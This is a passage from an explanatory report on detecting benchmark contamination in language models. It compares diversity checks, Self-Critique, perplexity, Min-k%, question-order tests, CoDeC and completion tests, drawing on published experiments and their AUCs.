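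Output limits can make the CV of response length either low or high. If all 50 samples reach a 512-token cap, the CV is 0, even though the full responses might have varied widely. If only some reach it, the CV can be high, as may have happened with Hakim's GSM8K responses. A tester should report how many responses the limit cut off before interpreting the CV.

### Do reasoning models write less on familiar problems?

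A model might also write less about a question it has seen because it needs less reasoning to answer it, but the evidence for this is limited. Hu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Leaks Membership*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-mini 100 passages from books known to be in their developers' training data and 100 from books published after May 2025. They asked for the next word and examined the returned reasoning, which for GPT-5-mini was only a summary. Both models used fewer words such as "hmm" and "wait" on the older books, by 0.69 standard deviations for Claude and 0.30 for GPT-5-mini.

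The researchers also sampled the reasoning repeatedly and measured how similar the versions were. For Claude, similarity did not differ significantly between seen and unseen passages (p = 0.85). GPT-5-mini's reasoning was more consistent on seen passages when compared token by token (0.42 standard deviations, p = 0.004), but not character by character. The researchers did not test total length, and their task, predicting the next word of a novel, is very different from solving a benchmark question. Hu and colleagues describe such surface measures as unstable.

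Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, separated familiarity from difficulty more carefully, though on an artificial task. They trained a model with about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes, each with a record of the steps a standard search algorithm took to solve it. The number of steps measured difficulty exactly. On new mazes of the same type, the model's working grew longer when the algorithm needed more steps. On some other types of maze, this relationship disappeared. The model solved only 5 of 100 mazes that had no walls, and on some of these easy problems it wrote until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

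Familiarity with the type of problem therefore made length follow the work required, rather than simply shortening responses. None of the test mazes were in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how memorising a particular item affects length. *Position* (2025), a critique of treating written reasoning as thought, argues that models trained to reason "efficiently" have been over-trained on one distribution of problems. On that view, short answers on familiar types of problem could reflect heavy practice rather than leaked questions.

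Memorisation may also leave length unchanged. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) made models give a final answer immediately by starting the response for them, and found that they were much more likely to be right on contaminated questions than on clean ones. The gap widened as the researchers allowed less of the reasoning. A model can thus have memorised an answer and still write a full-length derivation when allowed to, so the length of the derivation and its variation do not necessarily reveal memorisation.

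No study appears to have validated length CV as a detector of memorisation. Such a study would need a contaminated model and control items, both of which Hakim's checks lacked. It would also need to test for unusually high CVs as well as low ones, because a test for low CVs alone could do worse than chance on partly memorised items.

### When to expect low, high or unchanged variation

The following are predictions for repeated samples from one model, compared with what the same model would produce if it had not seen the item:

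| How the model answers | Wording | Length CV |
|---|---|---|
| Recites the same text almost every time | Nearly identical | Close to 0 |
| Sometimes recites a text much shorter or longer than its own derivations | Some near-copies | Usually higher |
| Sometimes recites a text about as long as its own derivations | Some near-copies | Similar or lower |
| Recalls the final answer but writes fresh working | Varied | Similar |
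| Cannot recite after light exposure | Varied | Similar |

A model is more likely to recite a solution in nearly the same words each time when it trained on many copies of the item, the solution is short and the temperature is low. Fewer copies, later training on other material, a longer solution or a higher temperature make mixed or varied answers more likely. Dong and colleagues, Sela, and Hou and colleagues all deliberately produced uniform wording through heavy contamination, so the evidence for that effect is good. The predictions about length follow from arithmetic and still need testing. DVD's results suggest that token probabilities may vary more in models trained on reworded items, but don't show whether answer length does.

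## When are answers uniform without contamination?

A model can give nearly the same answer 50 times to a question it has never seen. The format may allow only a few answers, or the question may have one natural solution. The tester may have sampled at a low temperature, or later stages of training may have narrowed the model's style and reasoning. Any of these can make a diversity test wrongly indicate contamination.

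### Short answers and easy questions

CDD does not work when the answer is a single letter. The edit limit is then 0.05 tokens, so only exact matches count, and these are common. A model that picks at random among four options matches its greedy answer in a quarter of samples on average, and the chance that none of 50 samples matches is less than one in a million. At the default threshold, CDD would therefore flag almost every item. A higher threshold would avoid flagging this model but would still flag an uncontaminated model that reliably answers correctly.

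Longer answers can also be uniform if a question has one obvious solution. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per question from 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. Their main measure of diversity is the average distance between the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each answer's meaning. After fine-tuning on worked reasoning, one version kept 36% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, where it was right 92% of the time, and 54% on MATH's geometry problems, where it was right 50% of the time. By another measure, the fully trained versions' 16 answers to a GSM8K question were as varied as 1.3 completely different answers.

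Some of this uniformity arises because the answers are correct. A problem has many wrong solutions but few natural correct ones, so a model's answers become less varied as it improves. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 57% to 64% of the fall in diversity remained in mathematics, but less than 10% remained on HumanEval. The later version of GPT-3.5 passed more of HumanEval's tests than the earlier one, so its higher peakedness there may partly reflect greater accuracy.

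A model's answers can also be uniform and wrong. TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions, and on this benchmark the most frequent of 16 answers was less accurate than a single greedy answer for every version of the model. CDD could flag such items, although a model that repeats a misconception is not reciting the reference answer.

### Low temperature

Suppose a clean model makes ten choices while writing an answer, and each time it gives its preferred option a probability of 0.8 and a single alternative 0.2. It takes the preferred option all ten times in 11% of samples at temperature 1, 39% at 0.6 and 99% at 0.2. Top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, can also reduce variety. A tester therefore needs to sample the control items with the same settings as the benchmark.

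The Olmo 3 experiment used a temperature of 0.6 for every version, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0. The low temperature probably made every version's answers less varied, but it cannot explain the differences between versions.

### Training that narrows a model's style

Between fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, many developers add preference training, which shows the model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable. Olmo 3's developers released the model after each stage, in three series. The table shows the change in diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks:

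| Series | Example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Preference training reduced diversity much more in Instruct than in Think, which had little left by then. Two other models had written all of Think's example answers, and Karouzos and colleagues suspect that this narrow source caused Think's large initial drop in diversity. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model but used examples from more sources, and it restored some diversity.

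Leaked benchmark answers can't explain most of this narrowing, because it also occurred on tasks with no reference answer. Diversity fell by 63% on story writing in both Think and Instruct, and by 78% in Think on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested topics. GSM8K's word-for-word overlap with the post-training data was at most 2%. The overlap was 7% to 30% for six other tasks, including HumanEval, so contamination may have contributed there. Matching exact words misses most reworded items, as the search of Olmo 3's data for semantic duplicates showed.

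These results are a greater problem for tests that compare meaning than for CDD, which counts token edits. The answers' meanings converged, but their wording generally stayed as varied as before or became more so. On story writing, Think's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. CDD can still raise false alarms, because the reinforcement-learning stage made wording more uniform on nearly all tasks. Chat versions of coding models also had higher peakedness than their base models in Dong and colleagues' extended tests. Sela found no peakedness on clean items, but the models in that study were small and had not gone through these later training stages.

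### Similar answers from different models

Different models can also give similar answers without memorising the same benchmark. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and sampled 50 responses to each at temperature 1. It compared the responses' embeddings using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. For responses from the same model, average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word. These requests have no correct answer that could have leaked, but the models may have learned from the same sources or from each other's outputs.

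Responses to the same request can exceed the 0.8 cut-off even when they express different ideas. Jiang and colleagues' baseline was responses to unrelated requests, which have very low similarity. In reply, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a baseline of responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same request. These responses had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained even against this higher baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% compared time to a river.

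The same problem affects checks like Hakim's, which compare answers from several models. Two models' answers to a word problem will share its names, numbers and topic even if the models solve it differently.

### Reinforcement learning on seen and unseen questions

Reinforcement learning may lead a model to settle on a few successful approaches and use them on new questions too. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, measured this in Qwen2.5-7B as they trained it on mathematics problems. They counted fragments of mathematical reasoning, each three words or symbols long, that appeared in at least half of the model's answers to a question:

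| Training step | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions used in training | 856 | 2,240 | 3,817 | 4,673 |
| Unseen questions | 840 | 1,684 | 2,639 | 3,476 |

Between steps 50 and 200, the increase in uniformity on unseen questions was 69% as large as on questions used in training. If the two sets were otherwise comparable, most of the increase came from reinforcement learning in general rather than from training on those particular questions.

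Zhang and colleagues used the remaining difference to build a detector, Min-kNN Distance. It samples 32 answers, finds the edit distance from each to its nearest neighbour, and averages the ten smallest distances. This suits models that alternate between a few approaches, whereas CDD compares every sample with a single greedy response. Its AUC averaged 0.70 across eight models, compared with 0.47 for CDD. Min-kNN Distance worked better at higher temperatures, because lower temperatures made answers more alike in general.

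For four of the eight models, however, the seen and unseen questions came from different sources, so the detector may have picked up differences in difficulty or style. The researchers had deliberately contaminated the other four, and on those the detector's AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.80 and averaged 0.68.

Token probabilities may not reveal contamination through reinforcement learning. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-7B on 640 questions, 64 of them from MATH-500. The reward depended on the final answer and its format, not on the reference solution. Afterwards, a test based on the probability of the reference solution had an AUC of 0.49, compared with 0.91 when they instead fine-tuned the model on the solutions twice.

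The contamination still affected the scores. Accuracy on the training questions rose from 14.1% to 17.0%, while accuracy on 64 held-out questions fell from 13.2% to 8.8%. The gap grew from 0.9 to 8.2 points (95% confidence interval for the final gap: 0.8 to 15.9). More than half of this increase came from the drop in held-out accuracy, so the gap overstates how much the model gained from having seen the training questions.

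A tester can separate general narrowing from the effect of a particular question by comparing the model with an earlier version. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proposes measuring how a model's success and behaviour on each question changed during reinforcement learning. A tester could also measure the change in answer diversity and flag a question only if its answers lost much more variety than answers to clean questions of similar difficulty. This requires access to the earlier version, and many developers release only the final model.

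### Asking the model for a different solution

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, looked for a signal that needs only the final model. They started with entropy, which measures uncertainty about the next token:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 when it is evenly split between two tokens. After reinforcement learning, entropy was close to 0 at many positions for both contaminated and clean questions, so low entropy alone can't show that a question was in the training data.

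Their test, Self-Critique, instead checks whether the model can leave its usual path:

1. The model answers the question with greedy decoding, and the tester records the entropy at each token.
2. The tester repeats the question along with that answer, describes the answer as possibly incorrect, and asks for a different line of reasoning or another solution.
3. The model answers again with greedy decoding, and the tester compares the two entropy sequences.

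The score is the cosine similarity of the two sequences, with the shorter one zero-padded at the end, multiplied by the shorter length divided by the longer. A high score suggests contamination, because the model seems to have followed the same path despite the request. The test needs token probabilities as well as text, but only for the few most likely tokens at each step.

Suppose the first answer has five tokens with entropies of 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1. An identical second answer scores 1. If the second answer stops after four tokens, the cosine similarity is 0.71, the length penalty is 4/5, and the score is 0.57. If it instead adds one zero-entropy token at the start but is otherwise identical, the peaks no longer line up and the score is 0. Real sequences are longer and less extreme, but a short new opening could still give a repeated solution a low score.

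Self-Critique may also wrongly flag easy questions as contaminated, for the same reason as simpler diversity tests. Martha's crayon problem, for example, has one natural solution, so an uncontaminated model asked for another approach might only be able to rephrase it.

### The RL-MIA experiments

Tao and colleagues built RL-MIA, a benchmark in which only some of the test questions are used in reinforcement learning. They added half of AIME 2024 and half of AIME 2025, each a set of 30 competition problems, to about 46,000 other mathematics problems. They also used two types of computer-generated logic puzzle. In Knights and Knaves puzzles, the solver works out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie, while in SAT puzzles, the solver finds values that make a logical formula true. For each type, they mixed 50 test puzzles into several hundred training puzzles and generated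 50 new ones that were kept out of training. Contaminated problems appeared two or three times in training.

The table shows the AUCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct:

| Benchmark | Items tested | Self-Critique, Qwen | CDD, Qwen | Self-Critique, DeepSeek | CDD, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
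| Knights and Knaves | 100 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| SAT | 100 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Average | | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

CDD's AUC for Qwen on Knights and Knaves was 0.47. Its F1 score was higher, at 0.67, but a test that flagged every item would have had the same F1 score because half the items were contaminated.

Showing the model its first answer was essential. Simply asking for an unconventional solution reduced detection to near chance. The exact wording of the request mattered little. Across five rewordings, the AUC for Qwen stayed between 0.70 and 0.76 on AIME 2025 and between 0.63 and 0.70 on Knights and Knaves.

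Earlier contamination made Self-Critique less effective. The researchers added half of GSM8K's test set to the reinforcement-learning data of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had probably seen many of the questions in pretraining. Self-Critique's AUC was 0.59 overall but 0.88 on the tenth of questions with the weakest signs of pretraining contamination. A model may stick to one solution for a question it learned in pretraining, whether or not the question appears again in reinforcement learning. However, the researchers used perplexity to estimate pretraining contamination, so the questions with weaker signs may also have been less predictable or harder.

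The main results are imprecise because the test sets are small. On the 100 SAT puzzles, Self-Critique's 95% confidence intervals were 0.56 to 0.76 for Qwen and 0.55 to 0.77 for DeepSeek. The uncertainty is greater for AIME, which has only 30 problems.

Zhang and colleagues later did not reproduce these results. They trained the same two models on the same two types of logic puzzle and obtained AUCs of only 0.43 to 0.54 for Self-Critique. Their SAT results, 0.49 for Qwen and 0.43 for DeepSeek, fall outside Tao and colleagues' confidence intervals. Those intervals reflect only the choice of puzzles, so differences between training runs may explain the discrepancy. Either way, 0.64 to 0.70 may be an optimistic estimate of how well Self-Critique works on a new model.

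### What can an AUC of 0.64 to 0.70 tell a tester?

Detectors with AUCs of 0.64 and 0.70 provide very little evidence about whether a single item is contaminated. If the scores of clean and contaminated items follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean items would catch about 18% of contaminated items at an AUC of 0.70 and about 13% at 0.64. Lowering the threshold so that the 0.70 detector catches 64% of contaminated items would wrongly flag 36% of clean ones.

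Actual detectors can do somewhat better than the bell curves suggest. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak et al., 2026) tested a detector that uses a model's internal activations. On one model, it had an AUC of 0.80 and caught 46% of contaminated questions at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with the 33% expected from bell curves with the same AUC. But the test had only 30 clean questions per model, so a 5% rate means just one or two false alarms.

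How many flags are correct also depends on how common contamination is. Take a benchmark of 1,000 items and a detector that catches 18% of contaminated items and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones:

| Contaminated items | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged items that are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 49 | 92% |
| 100 | 18 | 45 | 71% |
| 500 | 90 | 25 | 22% |

If only 20 items are contaminated, 49 of the 53 flagged items are clean. Even if the detector caught 46% of contaminated items, as LaRA did, it would flag only about nine of them, along with the same 49 clean items. The last row matches RL-MIA's even split between contaminated and clean items, so a detector that performs well in such an experiment can still flag mostly clean items when contamination is rare.

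A weak detector is more useful for judging a whole benchmark, because random variation averages out across items. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an AUC of 0.70 means that contaminated items score 0.74 standard deviations higher than clean ones on average. If all 100 items of a benchmark were contaminated, their average score would exceed that of 100 clean controls by about five standard errors, or by 3.6 with an AUC of 0.64. But if only one item in ten were contaminated, a detector with an AUC of 0.70 would need about 2,800 benchmark items and as many controls to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

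These calculations assume that the benchmark and control items differ only in contamination. When Fu and colleagues compared seen and unseen texts from different domains, the results of a perplexity test depended mainly on which domain the model predicted better. Tests based on entropy showed a similar pattern. An old benchmark of easy problems could therefore look contaminated next to new, harder ones, and testing more items would not correct the error.

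## How do tests of token probabilities and text completion compare?

A diversity check measures only how alike a model's answers are, so it cannot easily distinguish a memorised answer from an obvious one. Other methods test for knowledge that a model could hardly have without seeing the benchmark, such as the exact wording of a question or the order of the questions. Most of them require more access to the model than a diversity check.

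### Searching the training data

The most direct test is to search the training data for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) that also appear in the benchmark. Rewording breaks up these runs. For example, "Martha has 18 crayons and loses half of them" and "Tom has 18 marbles and gives half of them away" share no run longer than three words, so a search for five-word runs would not match them.

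Benchmarks that use text from common sources cause false alarms. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading benchmark whose passages come from Wikipedia. A search will find those passages in most training data even if the questions never leaked.

*IronLLM* (2026) describes a family of small models whose developers tried to reduce both errors. They gave rare runs of five more weight than common ones and looked for overlap in the answer as well as the question. They also used embeddings to find reworded questions in their fine-tuning data, and counted a match only if it had the same meaning and tested the same thing.

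### Perplexity and Min-k%

For a text of T tokens, a tester with access to token probabilities can compute

Perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T)

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, and so on. Low perplexity counts as a sign of contamination. Min-k% takes only the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their logarithms. The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few surprising words, which become less surprising if the model trains on the text. A value closer to zero therefore counts as a sign of contamination.

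For example, take three texts of ten tokens each:

| Text | Token probabilities | Perplexity | Min-20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question before training on it | Eight of 0.8, two of 0.01 | 3.0 | −4.6 |
| The same question after training | Eight of 0.8, two of 0.1 | 1.9 | −2.3 |
| An unseen text in plain words | Ten of 0.53 | 1.9 | −0.6 |

Both measures reflect the training. But the unseen text has the same perplexity as the contaminated question and a more suspicious Min-20% score. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-k% has this weakness on unseen text made of common words. Min-k%++, a refined version, adjusts each token's probability for how predictable its position was, but needs the model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary, which closed models don't provide.

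*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-k% and reported that its AUC on a set of Wikipedia texts was 7.4% better than the strongest earlier method's. More recent figures are modest. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), the average AUC of Min-k% across five models with up to 20 billion parameters was 0.56 to 0.62, depending on text length, and 0.53 to 0.58 on paraphrases. Perplexity did much better in Sela's experiments and also beat CDD, but those models had just been fine-tuned on the test items.

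### Testing for the order of the questions

Oren and colleagues designed a test with a known rate of false alarms. The order of a benchmark's questions is usually arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the benchmark should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order than to shuffled ones. A model trained on the published file may do so because it has learned the order.

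In the simplest version, the tester joins all the questions into one long text, computes its probability under the model, and repeats this with the questions shuffled. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled orders more probable than the published one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If the order is arbitrary, a tester who flags benchmarks at p ≤ 0.05 will wrongly flag at most 5% of clean ones. But 99 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.01, and very small p-values would take an impractical number of shuffles.

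A second version divides the benchmark into blocks of neighbouring questions. For each block, the tester computes

s = ln P(published order) − average of ln P(shuffled order)

and then uses a t-test to check whether s is above zero on average. If 50 blocks have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 5, the standard error is 0.71, t is 2.8 and p is about 0.003. The false-alarm rate is now approximate, but p-values can be far smaller.

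Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten small test sets. With ten copies of a test set in the training data, the second version of their test gave p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower. With one copy, the p-values were between 0.16 and 0.48, so it did not detect the contamination. It became reliable at about four copies.

Oren and colleagues then tested four public models on eight benchmarks. Apart from slight signs of contamination with MMLU, the only notable result was p = 0.001 for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy. If the models were clean, 31 tests would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about 3% of the time. They treated the result with caution.

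The guarantee fails if the published order isn't arbitrary. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 test files because the test flagged them in models that could not have seen MMLU. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models across many languages, reports p-values below 0.001 for the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral on four multilingual benchmarks. One of these benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage. If the file keeps them together, even a model that had never seen XQuAD might assign the published order a higher probability. The base version of Gemma did not, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

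The order test also misses contamination that doesn't preserve the benchmark's order, such as reworded questions or single questions scattered across web pages. It tests the benchmark as a whole, so it doesn't identify which items a model can recite.

### CoDeC

CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) measures whether examples from a benchmark help the model predict another item from it. If the benchmark is new to the model, an example shows it the format and vocabulary, and its confidence usually rises. If the model already knows the benchmark, the example adds little and may disrupt its recall. For each item x, the tester computes

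Δ(x) = average ln p with an example before x − average ln p without it

The CoDeC score is the share of items for which Δ is negative. If confidence falls on 85 of 100 items, the score is 85%.

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, which introduced CoDeC, compared datasets known to be in the training data of 13 models with datasets published later. CoDeC separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.999, while Min-k% reached 0.785. The paper recommends treating a score above 80% as a warning. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, often because their items varied too much for an example to help.

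CoDeC detects a model's familiarity with a kind of text, which is broader than contamination. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, the score was also high for MMLU questions the model had not been trained on. For OLMo 7B, scores for training datasets rose sharply during the first 2% of training and then stayed fairly stable. The model had not yet been trained on most of those datasets, so the scores must have reflected familiarity with their general character.

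This makes CoDeC a poor way to tell whether a benchmark's test questions leaked. Zarzecki and colleagues ran it on the training and held-out portions of four datasets, using four sizes of Pythia. It flagged both portions every time, so half of its 32 results were wrong. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 was trained on GSM8K's training questions but not its test questions, yet CoDeC flagged only the test questions.

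### Completing the question

A completion test gives the model the first part of an item and checks whether it can supply the rest. Completing the question is better evidence of memorisation than completing the answer, because a capable model can work out an answer but not the wording of a question. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by having it complete the questions. The tester needs only text outputs, and one greedy response per item is enough.

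A similar test for multiple-choice benchmarks hides one of the options and asks the model to supply it. The hidden option should be a wrong one, since the model may be able to derive the right one. It should also be hard to guess. If the visible options are 10, 20 and 40, a model that outputs 30 may have inferred it from the pattern.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogitTrace*, compared completion with other tests on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took items from MATH-500 and older AIME competitions, and labelled an item contaminated if the model could complete it exactly. Their clean items came from three other mathematics benchmarks. They also had GPT-4o mini reword all the items. The table gives the lowest and highest share of items flagged across the four models:

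| Test | Contaminated, original | Clean, original | Contaminated, reworded | Clean, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact completion | 100% | 9–14% | 4–19% | 3–6% |
| Recovering hidden text | 91–98% | 11–22% | 20–29% | 0–20% |
| Perplexity | 70–96% | 1–40% | 29–64% | 0–42% |
| Similarity of sampled answers | 60–78% | 18–33% | 51–84% | 21–45% |

The 100% in the first row follows from how the researchers chose the items, and that choice probably favours the hidden-text test too. The diversity test in the last row, which is based on CDD, was the only one of the four that still detected more than half of the contaminated items for every model after rewording, but it also flagged many items treated as clean. Some of those flags may be correct, because one of the three benchmarks treated as clean, Minerva Math, dates from 2022 and is older than all four models.

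Exact completion is a strict test, because a model that has partly memorised a question may change one word early on and then continue differently. Models may also refuse to reproduce text, as GPT-5.4 did for 4 of 30 items in a study of riddles. A failed completion is therefore weak evidence that the item was not in the training data.

### Do models that complete riddles also solve them?

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to relate completion to accuracy in recent large models. It used 30 riddles from the internet and a version of each altered to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, answering without extended reasoning,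 solved 84.9% of the originals and 50.7% of the altered versions. The figures for 100 people were 50.5% and 80.5%.

To test for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asked for the rest. They chose 40% after a pilot, because with 20% it was often unclear which riddle was meant, and with 60% what remained was mostly a stock ending such as "How is that possible?" They scored each completion from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words it shared, in order, with the true ending, and counted 0.8 or more as nearly verbatim.

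| Model | Nearly verbatim completions | Original riddles solved | Altered riddles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Among the nine models, those that completed more riddles also solved more of the originals (Spearman correlation 0.88, where 1 would mean identical rankings). This alone is weak evidence that memorisation produced the correct answers, because a stronger model may be better at both recalling text and solving riddles.

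Fascendini and colleagues also compared individual riddles, allowing for differences between models and between riddles. When a model's completion score for a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, and its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. That would raise an 80% chance on the original to 85% and lower a 50% chance on the altered version to 43%. General ability can't easily explain effects in opposite directions. Most likely, the models recalled the original answer and gave it where it no longer applied.

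The effect of memorisation varies between models, however. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but solved far more of the altered ones, so a model can have memorised a riddle and still solve an altered version of it.

### What Fu and colleagues found, and what has changed since

Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on contamination detection and identified eight assumptions behind the methods. They tested three of them on individual texts: that a model gives higher probabilities to texts it has seen, that it can reproduce their tokens, and that it is more certain about how they continue. Diversity checks rely on the third assumption, although Fu and colleagues measured certainty by the entropy of the next token instead of sampling responses.

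They compared up to 1,000 texts from a dataset's training portion with up to 1,000 from its held-out portion, so that the two groups differed only in whether the model had trained on them. On pretraining data from Pythia and OLMo 2, the AUCs in the datasets they highlighted were between 0.47 and 0.59 for all three assumptions. Results on fine-tuning data were mixed. On one medical dataset, perplexity reached an AUC of 0.99 and entropy 0.93, while the token-reproduction measure stayed below 0.5. On another medical dataset that the same model had trained on, no measure exceeded 0.60.

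Fu and colleagues concluded from evidence in earlier papers that six of the eight assumptions can fail. The other two were that a model can fill in key details of items it has seen, and that changing an item lowers accuracy if the model has memorised the answer. Neither had been shown to fail, but both were hard to test because they depend on specially prepared items.

Since then, detectors have improved mostly by judging whole datasets instead of single texts. Lau and colleagues developed a version of CoDeC that works from text alone. At each position tested, the tester gives the model the true text so far and asks for the next token, once with three similar texts from the same dataset placed in front and once without them. The added texts correct some predictions and make others wrong, and the score is the share of these changes that go from right to wrong. In one patent text from the training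 data, the added texts corrected 2 predictions and made 11 wrong, for a score of 0.85. In a patent text from 2025, they corrected 10 and made 1 wrong, for a score of 0.09.

Only about a tenth of positions change, so checking every token would waste most of the queries. The method checks up to 16 positions per text, choosing those where the preceding words also occur in the added texts. For 100 texts, this takes at most 3,200 queries.

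The first two columns of results below come from 11 models whose pretraining data are known. For the last column, the researchers took 16 datasets newer than the models' original training data, chose some at random, and fine-tuned 14 models on them for one pass. They did this for four random choices, which gave 56 fine-tuned models.

| Test | Whole datasets, pretraining | Single texts, pretraining | Whole datasets, random choice |
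|---|---|---|---|
| CoDeC | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Lau and colleagues' method (text only) | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Perplexity adjusted for compressibility | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Completing the next 50 tokens (text only) | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Min-k% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

For whole datasets, the two context-based methods are far better than anything Fu and colleagues tested. For single texts, completion and Min-k% are still close to guessing on pretraining data. The context-based methods look better on single texts too, but most of the unseen texts in that comparison were newer than the seen ones, a difference Fu and colleagues had avoided.

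*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) distinguishes invalid tests from underpowered ones, which earlier criticism often grouped together. A test is invalid if its clean reference texts differ from the suspect texts in ways unrelated to training. It is underpowered if the comparison is sound but uses too few items to detect the effect.

### Why differences in date or style can flatter a detector

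Researchers often use texts from before a model's training cutoff as the seen group and later texts as the unseen group. The model cannot have trained on the later texts, but they contain the names of new people, products and events. A model will assign those names low probability simply because they are new, so a perplexity test will appear to detect training. The Wikipedia texts first used to test Min-k% were split this way.

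One way to measure the problem is to test whether a program can separate the two groups without using the model. Lau and colleagues trained a simple classifier on words and letter sequences, and it separated their seen and unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.72. The completion test scored only slightly higher, at 0.73, and Min-k% scored lower, at 0.60.

The random-choice experiment removes this problem, because any difference in date or style is equally likely to favour either group. The score for the perplexity test adjusted for compressibility fell from 0.76 to 0.55, so much of its earlier success probably came from differences between the datasets. Min-k% improved, but the models had just been fine-tuned on a few datasets, which makes those datasets easier to detect than data seen in pretraining.

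Lau and colleagues also checked that their method responds to training rather than style. They used GSM8K and MBPP, which a text classifier can tell apart perfectly. When they fine-tuned Pythia-410M on neither benchmark or on both, their method could not separate the two (AUC 0.51 and 0.53). When they fine-tuned the model on only one, the AUC was about 0.95, and the benchmark it had seen always scored higher.

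Even two portions of the same benchmark can differ enough to cause a false positive. Zarzecki and colleagues tried LLM Dataset Inference, which combines several probability measures and compares a suspect dataset with a clean one. It flagged the training questions of MMLU and of DROP, a reading benchmark, for all three sizes of OLMo 2, although the model had not been trained on either set. The researchers suggest that the training and test questions differed in difficulty or style.

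Generating clean reference texts with a language model can make the problem worse. Zarzecki and colleagues tested one such method with 2,000 texts per dataset, about the size of a benchmark. A classifier that did not use the model under test could separate the real texts from the generated ones with AUCs of about 0.8 to 0.9. When the generator was trained on far more data, the AUC fell to about 0.55, and the method's correct verdicts rose from 12 to 23 out of 32.

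### What can a tester run on a closed model?

Completion and hidden-option tests, like diversity checks, need only the text a model generates. Perplexity, Min-k%, the order test and CoDeC need the probabilities the model assigns to text the tester supplies, and few commercial services now return these probabilities.

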